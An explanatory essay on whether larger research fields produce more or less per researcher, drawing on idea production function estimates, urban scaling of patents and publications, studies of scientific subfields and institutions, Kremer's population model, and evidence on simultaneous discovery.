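# Does a larger research field produce more or less per researcher?

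## What increasing and diminishing returns to field size mean

Returns to field size describe how the output of a scientific or technical field changes with the number of researchers active in it. Returns are constant if a field with twice as many researchers produces twice as much, so that output per researcher stays the same. They are increasing if output more than doubles, and diminishing if it less than doubles. Economists, sociologists of science and physicists who study cities have tried to measure these returns and have reached different answers. They disagree partly about facts and partly because the question "If a field doubles its researchers, does it learn twice as fast?" can refer to several comparisons. The answer for a single field can be yes on one comparison and no on another.

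### Three different comparisons

One way to study size is to compare large and small communities at the same date. An analyst might plot inventions against residents for every city in a country and fit a curve of the form "output is proportional to size to the power b", where b is called the scaling exponent. If b is above 1, the relation is superlinear. With b = 1.15, for example, a city with twice the residents has about 2.2 times the inventions, or 11% more per resident. If b is below 1, the relation is sublinear. With b = 0.85, a city with twice the residents has about 1.8 times the inventions, or 10% fewer per resident.

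A research funder usually wants to know how much faster a particular field would advance this year with 2,000 researchers than with 1,000, given the same existing knowledge and equipment. An elasticity measures this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. Elasticities and scaling exponents are easy to confuse because both are slopes on logarithmic axes. But an elasticity isolates the effect of one input, while a scaling exponent also includes the effects of whatever else tends to come with size. For example, large cities may have better universities and richer firms, which may account for some of their extra inventions.

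Historians of technology mostly study a single field over a long period. They can compare the field in 1970 with itself in 2010, after both its workforce and its knowledge have grown. By then researchers have solved the easier problems, though they also have better tools. A fall in output per researcher could therefore come from crowding, from the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, or from both.

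Urban research shows that comparisons across places can be poor predictors of change over time. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (2026) distinguishes the exponent across many cities at one date from the path of a single city as its population changes, and there is no general reason for the two to match. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) compared built-up area with population in 275 Chinese cities between 2000 and 2016, and found that the pattern across cities did not hold for individual cities as they grew. Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2019), however, found closer agreement on average in *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities*, which followed economic output and the length of water networks in 5,507 Brazilian municipalities. Each municipality had its own exponent over time, but the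 average came close to the cross-sectional exponent once they removed external influences and kept only places that were growing fast enough. A cross-section may therefore describe the average history of many places and still be a poor guide to any one of them. These studies measured land, water networks and economic output rather than discoveries, but the same caution applies to using a comparison of large and small research fields to predict what will happen when one field expands.

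### The idea production function

Economists separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of a more advanced field with an equation called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the productivity of a whole economy. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the overall pace. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995. Economists first used it for the productivity of whole economies and later for particular technologies in computing, agriculture and medicine (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024).

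The exponent λ (lambda) measures the immediate returns to research effort. It is the elasticity of the current rate of progress with respect to current effort, so it is the relevant exponent for the funder's question. If effort doubles overnight, the rate of progress is multiplied by 2^λ, so it doubles when λ = 1 and rises by 41% when λ = 0.5. Values below 1 represent what economists call the "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. Values above 1 are also mathematically possible and would mean that researchers make one another more productive.

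The exponent β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. With effort unchanged, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. When β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and a permanent increase in their number raises that rate permanently. Paul Romer's influential 1990 growth model has this property. When β is above zero, progress slows unless research effort keeps rising.

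The equation describes percentage growth, which affects what "harder" means. If a fixed team of plant breeders adds one bushel per acre to crop yields every year, its output is constant in bushels but shrinks as a percentage of the rising yield. Here β = 1. When β is between 0 and 1, a fixed team's improvements grow in absolute terms but still shrink as percentages, and when β is above 1, they shrink on both measures. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) counted ideas as percentage improvements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and they conceded that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

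Research effort, S, is broader than field size because it can include equipment and computing power as well as people. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a field doubles its headcount without adding laboratories, its effort less than doubles when laboratories are counted.

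### What steady growth reveals, and what it hides

Suppose a technology improves at a constant percentage rate, g_A, while research effort grows at a constant rate, g_S. For the left side of the equation to stay constant, the right side must stay constant too. The term S^λ grows at the rate λ·g_S, and the term A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_A. They cancel only if the two rates are equal, which gives

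g_A = λ·g_S / β

The ratio λ/β is the cumulative returns to research, r. Rearranging the formula gives r = g_A/g_S, so on a steady path the two growth rates are enough to calculate r.

Erdil and colleagues solve the equation and find that the increase in A^β over any period is proportional to the sum of S^λ over that period. If a field had always put in twice the effort, that sum would be 2^λ times as large. Once the starting level is negligible, the technology would therefore be 2^(λ/β), or 2^r, times as advanced. On a steady path, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

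Bloom and colleagues estimate that US research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives values of β that fit US economic history under two assumptions about λ. If λ = 1, β is 3.1, and steady growth is 1 × 4.3 / 3.1, or 1.39% a year. If λ = 0.75, β is 2.4, and steady growth is 0.75 × 4.3 / 2.4, or 1.34% a year. No real growth record could distinguish between these two cases, because r = λ/β is nearly the same in both, at about 0.32 and 0.31. λ = 0.5 with β = 1.55 would fit equally well.

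Crowding and harder problems could each help explain why output per researcher has fallen. An analyst who assumes more crowding (a lower λ) attributes less of the decline to harder problems, and so also estimates a lower β. Data from a period of steady growth therefore determine the ratio between λ and β but reveal almost nothing about λ itself.

To estimate λ, a researcher needs data from periods when research effort sped up or slowed down and the technology responded. Erdil and colleagues point out that the equation has three unknown constants, so even perfect data would have to cover at least three periods, and noisy data would have to cover more. In many cases, they found that no measure of research effort explained a technology's progress significantly better than assuming λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect. Few people believe that assumption, so the result shows how little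 information a typical record of progress contains. They also found that the shortcut of dividing the two growth rates can mislead when growth is not steady and λ is small.

### A sudden tenfold increase

λ has little visible effect when the research workforce grows steadily, but it matters a great deal when the workforce changes abruptly. If research effort jumps tenfold and then keeps growing at 4.3% a year from its new level, progress immediately becomes 10 times faster with λ = 1, but only about 3.2 times faster with λ = 0.5.

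The surge does not last, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) derives a formula for how long growth takes to move halfway back to its steady rate. The results below come from applying it to three pairs of values that fit the same history.

| λ | β | Steady growth per year | Speed-up just after the jump | Time for half the surge to fade | Eventual gain in technology level |
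|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.39% | 10 times | about 2 years | 2.1 times |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.34% | 5.6 times | about 5 years | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.39% | 3.2 times | about 13 years | 2.1 times |

The last column compares the technology with where it would have been without the jump. The eventual gain is 10^r, which is nearly the same in every row because r is. A low λ makes the surge weaker and longer. A forecast of where a technology will be in a century depends mostly on r, while a forecast for the next two years depends heavily on λ.

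The equation also treats λ as the same number at every scale, which is a problem for very large increases in effort. With λ = 0.75, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that 100 times the effort makes research about 30 times faster. They also consider an alternative in which researchers take on the tasks that are easiest to divide up first, so extra people become less and less useful. The elasticity then starts at 0.75 and falls, so a tenfold increase in effort makes progress 2.7 times faster instead of 5.6 times, and a ten-million-fold increase makes it only about 13 times faster. A measurement of λ from modest changes in a workforce fits both versions, so it can't be used to predict the effect of an enormous change.

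### How returns can diminish and increase in the same field

Cumulative returns can be above 1 even when immediate returns are below 1, because r also depends on β. Computer chips are the standard example. Jones reports a β of about 0.2 for the number of transistors on a chip, assuming λ = 1, which makes r about 5. If λ were 0.5, the same history would imply a β of about 0.1, and r would still be about 5. In that case, doubling the number of chip researchers in a given year would raise the rate of progress by only 41%, so progress per researcher would fall by 29%. But doubling the effort throughout the industry's history would have produced chips with about 32 times as many transistors.

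In the chip industry, returns diminish when we look at the effect of hiring more engineers this year, but they increase when we compare total effort with total improvement. Keeping transistor counts doubling every two years took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period Jones describes as at the start. For the US economy as a whole, with r near 0.32, returns diminish on both measures. Whether r is above or below 1 matters especially if a technology can help do the research that improves it, as AI may.

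The same equation explains why comparing fields can give yet another number. If two fields are identical except that one has always had twice as many researchers, and neither learns from the other, they will improve at the same percentage rate once both have settled into steady growth, but the larger field's level will be 2^r times the smaller one's. An analyst who compared their growth rates would conclude that size has no effect, while one who compared their levels would find a scaling exponent of r. To observe λ, an analyst would have to see one of the fields suddenly double in size.

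Real fields do learn from one another, because ideas are nonrival, meaning one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but programmers need to write the spreadsheet program only once. Likewise, a company can double its production by building a second factory with the same machines and number of workers, reusing the original design. Since doubling the physical inputs alone doubles production, doing so and also improving the design more than doubles it.

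Nonrivalry produces one important kind of increasing returns, which is easy to mistake for a claim about output per researcher. In Jones's model, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it, so a larger society can be richer per person even though each of its researchers adds less. Suppose that a society doubles both its population and its number of researchers, that r is 0.32, and that income per person rises in proportion to the technology level. Income per person eventually becomes about 25% higher than it would have been, while the technology level per researcher is more than a third lower.

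Nonrivalry also makes it hard to decide which group's size to measure. Jones warns against applying the model country by country, since Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only through the ideas of their own researchers. The same is true of cities and subfields. If a small community draws on discoveries from everywhere, its progress depends little on how many researchers it has, and comparing it with a larger community will understate what researchers contribute in total.

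### Why the measure of output matters

Papers are the easiest output to count, and perhaps the least informative. Researchers need publications to advance their careers, so a field with twice as many researchers will probably publish about twice as many papers whether or not it learns twice as much. Some economists even count papers as an input. In their study of cancer deaths, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort first by the number of publications and then by the number of clinical trials. Research productivity fell by 0.6% a year on the first measure and 5.7% a year on the second.

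Citations come closer to measuring influence, but they themselves depend on field size. A growing field produces more new papers to cite the old ones, so average citations can rise without any improvement in the work. Attention is also limited, and a paper can gain a larger share of a field's citations only if other papers' shares shrink.

Measuring a field's output in patents can reverse the conclusion. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked the patents of US firms to census records from 1977 to 2021. Research inputs roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which other economists read as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Yet patents per dollar of research spending rose in the full sample, though they fell among publicly traded companies. Growth in a firm's patents also continued to predict growth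 in its productivity, and the decline in growth relative to research inputs came from the part of growth that patents did not explain. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents capture only some ideas. Changes in patent law can also alter the count without any change in the research, although their estimates allow for changes that affect all firms at once.

Economy-wide studies generally use total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. It reflects the practical value of ideas, but also regulation, market structure and mistakes in the accounts. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate in which China's productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004 and another that puts growth near zero. Since r is the growth of output divided by the growth of effort, research in China seems to have had substantial returns on the first estimate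 and almost none on the second. Estimates of research effort are uncertain too. In an *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues converted US research spending into researchers with two alternative wage series, and β for the whole economy came out at 2.5 and 2.6 instead of 3.1.

Direct measures of technical performance, such as crop yields or transistors per chip, are usually the closest to what a field's researchers are trying to improve. For AI the usual choice is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than the number of transistors on a chip. Erdil and colleagues point out that a new method may save a larger share of the computing power in big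 applications than in small ones, and that the computing power needed to do well on a narrow test can fall quickly while a broader test shows much less progress. Two analysts with identical records of the AI workforce could therefore get different values of r just by choosing different tests.

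## The case that larger communities produce more per person

Much of the evidence for increasing returns comes from cities. Censuses count residents and patent offices record where inventors live, so analysts can compare the inventive output of hundreds of communities, from towns of 50,000 to New York. Scientific fields have vaguer boundaries and no census. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) found that large US cities produce more patents per resident than small ones. They thought it very likely that their conclusions extended to other social organisations, such as companies. If they also extend to research fields, each new researcher makes the others more productive.

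### Contacts grow faster than population

The proposed mechanism is that people get ideas from one another, and the number of possible contacts grows faster than the number of people. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people can form 45 pairs and 20 can form 190, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the pairs and gives each member about twice as many potential contacts. If output were proportional to the number of possible pairs, its scaling exponent would be close to 2.

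Nobody can keep up with a million acquaintances, so the real exponent should be much lower. Theories based on interaction predict 7/6, or about 1.17, according to *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*. This value follows if each resident's contacts are proportional to population density and a city's area grows as its population N to the power 5/6. Density and contacts per resident then both grow as N^(1/6), so total contacts grow as N × N^(1/6) = N^(7/6).

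Bettencourt and colleagues estimated exponents for a wide range of urban quantities, some of which appear below. Their US cities are metropolitan areas, each a core city and the surrounding counties from which many people commute. R² is the share of the variation among cities, on a logarithmic scale, that population accounts for.

| Quantity | Cities and year | Exponent | 95% confidence interval | R² |
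|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331 in the US, 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | 0.72 |
| Inventors | 331 in the US, 2001 | 1.25 | 1.22–1.27 | 0.76 |
| Private R&D employment | 266 in the US, 2002 | 1.34 | 1.29–1.39 | 0.92 |
| R&D employment | 295 in China, 2002 | 1.26 | 1.18–1.43 | 0.93 |
| Total wages | 361 in the US, 2002 | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | 0.96 |
| Total employment | 331 in the US, 2001 | 1.01 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.98 |
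| Petrol stations | 318 in the US, 2001 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.93 |

Suppose a city of 500,000 people produces 100 patents a year. With an exponent of 1.27, a city of a million should produce 100 × 2^1.27, or about 241. Patents per 100,000 residents rise from 20 to about 24, a gain of 21%. Each further doubling brings the same percentage gain, so a city of 5 million should produce about 1,860 patents, or 37 per 100,000 residents.

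The theory is more persuasive because it fits many quantities besides patents. Jobs and homes, which people need in roughly fixed numbers, have exponents close to 1. Shared infrastructure, such as roads and petrol stations, has exponents below 1. Quantities that depend on people meeting one another have exponents above 1, including new AIDS cases (1.23) and serious crimes (1.16). Walking speed also rises with population, with an exponent of 0.09, so people walk about 6% faster in a city twice as large. More frequent contact could explain both a big city's extra patents and its extra disease, whereas good universities might explain only the patents.

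For scientific papers, the exponent is higher still. Nomaler, Frenken and Heimeriks (2014), in *On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas*, assigned about 4.4 million publications from 1996–2008 to 923 US urban areas, splitting each paper among the addresses listed on it. They estimated an exponent of 1.79 with an ordinary regression and 1.68 with a regression that allowed for uneven scatter. On the lower estimate, a city with twice the residents publishes 60% more papers per resident.

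Their results differ greatly between disciplines. With the allowance for scatter, the exponent is 1.72 for medicine, 1.54 for biochemistry and genetics, 1.41 for both engineering and physics, 1.27 for computer science, 1.18 for mathematics and 1.03 for economics. It is below 1 for the arts and humanities (0.94) and veterinary science (0.85). Nomaler and colleagues suggest that medical and engineering researchers settle in large cities to be near patients and companies. That explanation fits the low figure for veterinary science, since many of the animals vets treat live on farms. The contact theory explains these differences less well, since mathematicians and economists presumably benefit from conversation as much as medical researchers do.

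The scatter around the line is also very wide, especially among cities with fewer than about 500,000 residents. Most of these publish little, but a few with a large university publish a great deal. Ames, Iowa, the home of Iowa State University, has about 80,000 residents and produced about 16,000 papers, whereas the fitted equation predicts about 90. For New York, the equation predicts about 774,000 papers, but the city produced 253,000. A town's output seems to depend mainly on whether someone once founded a university there, rather than on how many people live there.

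### More inventors, but hardly more patents per inventor

In the table, patents grow as city population to the power 1.27 and inventors as population to the power 1.25. Patents per inventor therefore grow as population to the power 0.02, a gain of just over 1% for each doubling of population. Large cities have more patents per resident mainly because a larger share of their residents are inventors.

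Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky (2007), in *Invention in the city*, tested this directly with US patents granted between 1980 and 2001, in a database of nearly 2.9 million patents and 2.1 million inventors. They considered two explanations. Inventors might make up the same share of every city's population but produce more patents each in large cities because they have more contacts there. Or patents per inventor could be the same everywhere, with inventors making up a larger share of the population in large cities.

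The data supported the second explanation. The number of inventors scaled with population to the power of 1.24, and the number of patents scaled with the number of inventors to the power of 0.98. Patents per inventor showed no significant relation to population. Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky also mapped which inventors had shared a patent. A city with twice as many of these links had only about 77% more patents, so they concluded that links between co-inventors could not explain the advantage of large cities. Inventors also learn from people they never share a patent with, so this result rules out only one version of the contact theory. The finding on patents per inventor is harder to reconcile with any version, because useful conversations of any kind should eventually raise that number.

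For a research field, size means the number of researchers, so the relevant exponent is 0.98, which implies roughly constant returns. However, only people who obtain a patent count as inventors. If a large city helped many unsuccessful researchers obtain their first patent, the numbers of inventors and patents would both rise, and the ratio between them would hide the improvement. Counting everyone who works in private R&D avoids this problem but makes large cities look worse. R&D employment has an exponent of 1.34, against 1.27 for patents, so a city twice as large has about 5% fewer patents per R&D worker. This is a rough estimate because the two exponents come from slightly different sets of cities and adjacent years.

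Returns in the same cities look lower still when measured over time. Between 1980 and 2000, the average number of inventors per metropolitan area rose 3.3-fold, from 633 to 2,069, while the average number of patents rose 2.5-fold. Patents per inventor fell from 1.03 to 0.79. Part of the fall must come from larger teams, because the average number of inventors on a patent grew from 1.6 to 2.5, which lowers the count for each person. But team size was almost uncorrelated with city size, so larger teams in large cities cannot be hiding a productivity advantage there.

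The US may be unusual. Fritsch and Wyrwich (2020), in *Is innovation (increasingly) concentrated in large cities?*, compared 14 developed countries and found that South Korea and the US were extreme in how heavily large cities dominate patenting. Across the 14 countries, inventors in large cities did not generally have more patents than inventors in rural areas.

Studies that follow individual inventors provide better evidence for increasing returns. Turner and Weil (2025), in *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, rely on one by the economist Enrico Moretti. He compared the same inventors at different times and estimated that a 1% increase in the number of inventors working nearby in the same field raises each inventor's output by about 0.06%. Doubling a cluster would then make each inventor about 4% more productive. Earlier studies compared patents per person and job density across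 cities and found elasticities of 0.17 to 0.20, or a gain of about 12% to 15% from doubling the density. Turner and Weil prefer Moretti's smaller estimate because it better accounts for productive inventors tending to move to productive places.

They then calculated what the US would have lost without its largest cities. If every city had enjoyed only the advantages of a city of one million people, the country would have produced 7% fewer patents from 2000 to 2009. With an elasticity of 0.20, the loss would have been 18%. These losses are small given that the largest tenth of cities produced 65% of patents in 2010. Most of that inventive work would still have taken place, but in smaller cities. Even these figures may be too high for a research community. Turner and Weil point out that if a city of two million people with 20,000 researchers split in half and all the researchers stayed together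 in one half, its patenting might not fall at all.

### Statistical objections to urban scaling

Critics have also questioned whether the exponents describe cities correctly. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that city-wide totals make the relation look stronger than it is. Large cities have more of almost everything, so total patents will closely track population even if patents per resident depend little on it. The exponent of 1.27 and its R² of 0.72 imply that, on a logarithmic scale, population accounts for 72% of the variation in total patents but only about 10% of the variation in patents per resident. The average trend may still be real, but population is a poor predictor of patents per resident in any particular city.

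Another objection is that the exponents can change when analysts redraw city boundaries, as Elsa Arcaute and colleagues showed. Turner and Weil give a small example. They found that output per person in US cities rises with population with an elasticity of 0.08, whereas an earlier study ran the same regression on data from a decade earlier, with slightly different boundaries, and found 0.13. Bettencourt and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used commuting zones, which match the real extent of a local economy better than administrative borders do. That choice is reasonable for wages but less obviously right for research, where the relevant community may be one campus or one industry.

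Leitão and colleagues argued that a test of whether an exponent differs from 1 depends on assumptions about the scatter around the line. An ordinary regression on logarithms treats a given percentage deviation as equally likely in small and large cities, although small cities usually vary more. When Nomaler and colleagues allowed for uneven scatter, the exponent for dentistry fell from 1.04 to 0.69 and the one for other health professions fell from 1.18 to 0.79, so apparent increasing returns became diminishing ones. The exponent for medicine fell only from 1.78 to 1.72. Bettencourt and colleagues checked their results by grouping cities into size classes and fitting cumulative distributions. An exponent as high as 1.27 is also less vulnerable to this objection than one of 1.05.

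The most serious statistical objection is the familiar gap between comparisons across cities and the growth of a single city. Depersin and Barthelemy found an example in traffic congestion. Pooling many cities and years produced what looked like a single nonlinear law, but individual cities followed different paths that depended on their histories. Barthelemy and Ulysse Marquis explain how this can happen in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*. Let x be the logarithm of a city's population, b_i the exponent of city i as it grows, and a_i the height of its path on a logarithmic plot. Then the exponent across cities is

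b_cross = mean(b) + Cov(x, a)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (b_i − mean(b))·x)/Var(x)

The first term is the average exponent of cities as they grow. The second is positive if larger cities are on higher paths, whatever the reason. The third depends on whether larger cities respond more strongly to growth. Suppose patents grew in proportion to population in every city, but governments had built their research universities mainly in cities that were already large. The first term would be 1, the second would be positive, and the exponent across cities would be above 1 even though no city produced more patents per resident as it grew.

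Marquis and Barthelemy found gaps of this kind in real data. In 19 cities with long records, built-up area grew almost in proportion to population within each city, yet the exponent across the cities was between 0.5 and 0.7. For total wages in 363 US metropolitan areas, the exponent across cities was about 1.13 in 2006 and stayed stable from 1969 to 2015, but the average exponent within cities was between 4 and 5.

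Bettencourt and others replied to earlier comparisons of this kind that exponents within a city become very large when the quantity being measured has a strong trend of its own. For example, if a city's population grows by 1% a year and its total wages by 5%, the exponent within the city is 5, even if most of the wage growth comes from inflation and national economic growth. Following one city over time therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size either, so neither kind of comparison gives the elasticity that a research funder needs.

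New estimates for patents also cast doubt on a fixed law. Turner and Weil used 275 metropolitan areas with constant boundaries and found an exponent of 1.11 in 1900, 1.35 in 1950 and 1.41 in 2010. So a city twice as large as another had about 8% more patents per resident in 1900 and 33% more in 2010. The number of possible contacts among a given number of people did not change over the twentieth century, so it can't explain the rise by itself. The rise seems more likely to come from changes in where companies and universities did their research, although contact may also have become more valuable as inventions became more complex.

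### Research fields and institutions

*Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies the same method to science, with authors in place of residents. It divides physics, mathematics and economics into subfields using the subject codes attached to papers (851 codes in physics, 767 in mathematics and 129 in economics). The records cover roughly four decades. For each subfield, it counts everyone who had ever published in it and compares that number with several totals.

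| Exponent | Physics | Mathematics | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers against authors | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Papers against author appearances | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| References given against authors | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Citations received against authors | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.15 |

A subfield with twice as many authors has about 5% more papers per author in mathematics, 3% more in physics and less than 1% more in economics. Dong and colleagues describe these returns as marginal. They also note that the results resemble the relation between patents and the number of inventors in cities, and are much weaker than the relation between patents and urban population.

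Even the small advantage may come from how Dong and colleagues counted authors. Their main figures total papers and authors over all years, so a researcher who published for 30 years counts once. Older subfields have had more time to accumulate long careers, which would raise their papers per author. If older subfields also tend to be larger, this would make larger subfields look more productive. When Dong and colleagues examined one year at a time, the exponents were lower, for reasons they could not identify.

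The second row of the table counts people once for each paper they appear on. Papers divided by author appearances equals one divided by the average team size, so exponents below 1 mean that larger subfields have larger teams. Their researchers appear on more papers but share each one with more people. The effect is strongest in physics, where papers on particle colliders and storage rings had almost 18 authors on average. When Dong and colleagues removed physics papers with more than ten authors, the exponent rose from 0.88 to 0.98 for author appearances and from 1.04 to 1.09 for individual authors.

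Citation counts are more favourable to larger communities. An author in a mathematics or economics subfield twice as large receives about 11% more citations. Some of this increase is probably due to citing habits, since authors in larger subfields also give more references, about 7% more per author in mathematics and 3% more in economics. Larger subfields also have more people to cite each paper, so the extra citations don't necessarily mean that the work is more useful.

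Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, followed six new fields as they grew, whereas Dong and colleagues compared subfields of different sizes. They fitted a power law relating the number of papers published each year to the number of authors who entered the field that year. An exponent above 1 means that papers per new author rise as more authors enter. The exponent was 1.37 for quantum computing, 1.32 for carbon nanotubes, 1.28 for cosmological inflation (a theory of the early universe) and 1.13 for cosmic strings, a rival theory. It was below 1 in both biomedical fields, at 0.87 for H5N1 bird flu and 0.78 for prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease. When the number of new authors per year doubled, papers per new author rose by about 29% in quantum computing and fell by about 14% in prion research.

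The history of quantum computing suggests one reason for these differences. Its exponent was 1.00 until about 1994 or 1995 and rose to 1.37 after researchers found important new algorithms and ran early experiments. The field and the opportunities in it were both growing rapidly at the time. The discoveries could have caused both, in which case the field's size would not explain the extra papers per newcomer. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues also suggest that generous funding and media attention helped quantum computing and nanotubes. They interpret an exponent below 1 as a typical sign of closing opportunities, but that seems wrong for bird flu, a young field that was expanding rapidly with no sign of saturation.

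Another problem is that their denominator counts only new authors, even though established authors continue to write papers. As a field ages, it accumulates established authors, whose papers can raise the ratio of papers to new authors even if nobody becomes more productive. An exponent above 1 in these data therefore does not show that output per active researcher was rising.

*The emergence of heterogeneous scaling in research institutions* (Burghardt, He and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test of the contact mechanism in science, because it measures both collaboration and output. It uses millions of papers in computer science, physics, mathematics and sociology to follow thousands of universities and laboratories as they grew. The number of collaborations rose faster than the number of researchers, with an average exponent of about 1.2, so doubling an institution's size gave each researcher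 about 15% more collaborations. But the exponents for the number of papers clustered around 1.0, so papers per researcher stayed roughly constant. Larger institutions formed larger teams, which may account for many of the extra collaborations.

More contact did not lead to more papers per person, but it might have led to better ones. Burghardt and colleagues tested this by comparing each institution's collaboration exponent with the average impact of its papers after five years. In physics, the correlation was 0.27 for collaborations with outsiders and 0.09 for those within the institution. In sociology, it was 0.19 for both. They found no significant correlation in computer science or mathematics. Any improvement in larger institutions' work from having more colleagues is too small or too irregular to appear clearly in these data.

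### Population and technology over the long run

The economist Michael Kremer made a different argument for the benefits of size, which does not require anyone to become more productive. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. A population twice as large then produces twice as many inventions, and because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use all of them. Kremer's basic equation is

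growth rate of technology = g · p

where p is population and g is research productivity per person. In the notation of the idea production function, with the whole population as research effort, λ is 1 and β is 0.

Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, so population grows as technology improves. If land's share of output is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. The additional people produce more inventions, which support a still larger population. The population growth rate should therefore be proportional to the size of the population, which makes growth faster than exponential.

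The historical record shows this kind of acceleration. In Kremer's data, the world's population was about 5 million in 5000 BC and was growing by 0.03% a year. It was 170 million and growing by 0.06% in the year 1, 1.6 billion and growing by 0.8% in 1900, and 3 billion and growing by 2% in 1960. The relation is not exactly proportional. From 5000 BC to 1960, population rose about 600-fold and its growth rate 60-fold, but from the year 1 to 1960 they rose 18-fold and 36-fold. Growth slowed after 1960, which Kremer attributed to richer families having fewer children.

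Population growth might have accelerated for other reasons, so Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with larger initial populations later had faster technological progress and faster population growth. The comparison is useful because these societies, unlike modern countries, could use only their own inventions. But there were few such societies, and they differed in many ways besides population.

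Kremer's model also allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 1 instead of 0, population growth is proportional to population to the power 2/3, so it still accelerates. Growth can also accelerate despite crowding. With land's share at one third, the exponent becomes λ − β/3, which is still positive if λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Kremer went further, arguing from a general version of the model that it can fit history only if total research output rises at least in proportion to population. But Kremer's data count all inhabitants, and the share of people doing research has changed greatly over the centuries, so this conclusion doesn't carry over directly to the number of researchers in a field.

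Bettencourt and colleagues derived a similar acceleration for cities, but theirs depends on increasing returns. They assumed that a city produces resources in proportion to N^b, uses a fixed amount to maintain each resident and uses the rest to add new ones. If b is below 1, the city eventually stops growing. If b is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its maintenance, it grows faster than exponentially and the equation reaches an infinite population in finite time, typically within a few decades for a large city. Since resources run out first, they concluded that a city can avoid stagnation or collapse only through major innovations, and that each must come sooner than the last. They found that New York's population went through successive periods of accelerating growth that fitted this pattern with an exponent of 1.09. Kremer's model produces faster-than-exponential growth with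 no increase in output per inventor, so acceleration alone is not evidence that larger communities make their members more productive.

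## The case that researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work

Kremer's model assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of how many others are trying. But if two people invent the same thing in the same year, the second adds much less than the first, so doubling the number of inventors less than doubles the number of useful inventions. This "stepping on toes" effect is the usual reason for expecting λ, the immediate returns to research effort, to be below 1. The phrase also covers other losses, such as careless work by researchers hurrying to beat a rival and time spent learning what colleagues have done.

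### Simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases, which the sociologist Robert Merton later called multiples. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. He had proposed more broadly in 1961, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". If he was right, doubling the number of researchers in a field would mostly produce the same discoveries somewhat sooner.

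A list of examples can't show how common multiples are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that a rival had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project. Assuming that the average project was half finished, Clancy puts the risk of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5%. Patents overlap even less often. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about 0.02% of the number of successful applications from a period of similar length.

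The best count of duplicated work comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could therefore identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams independently finished the same structure. These races involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their sample, or about 5%.

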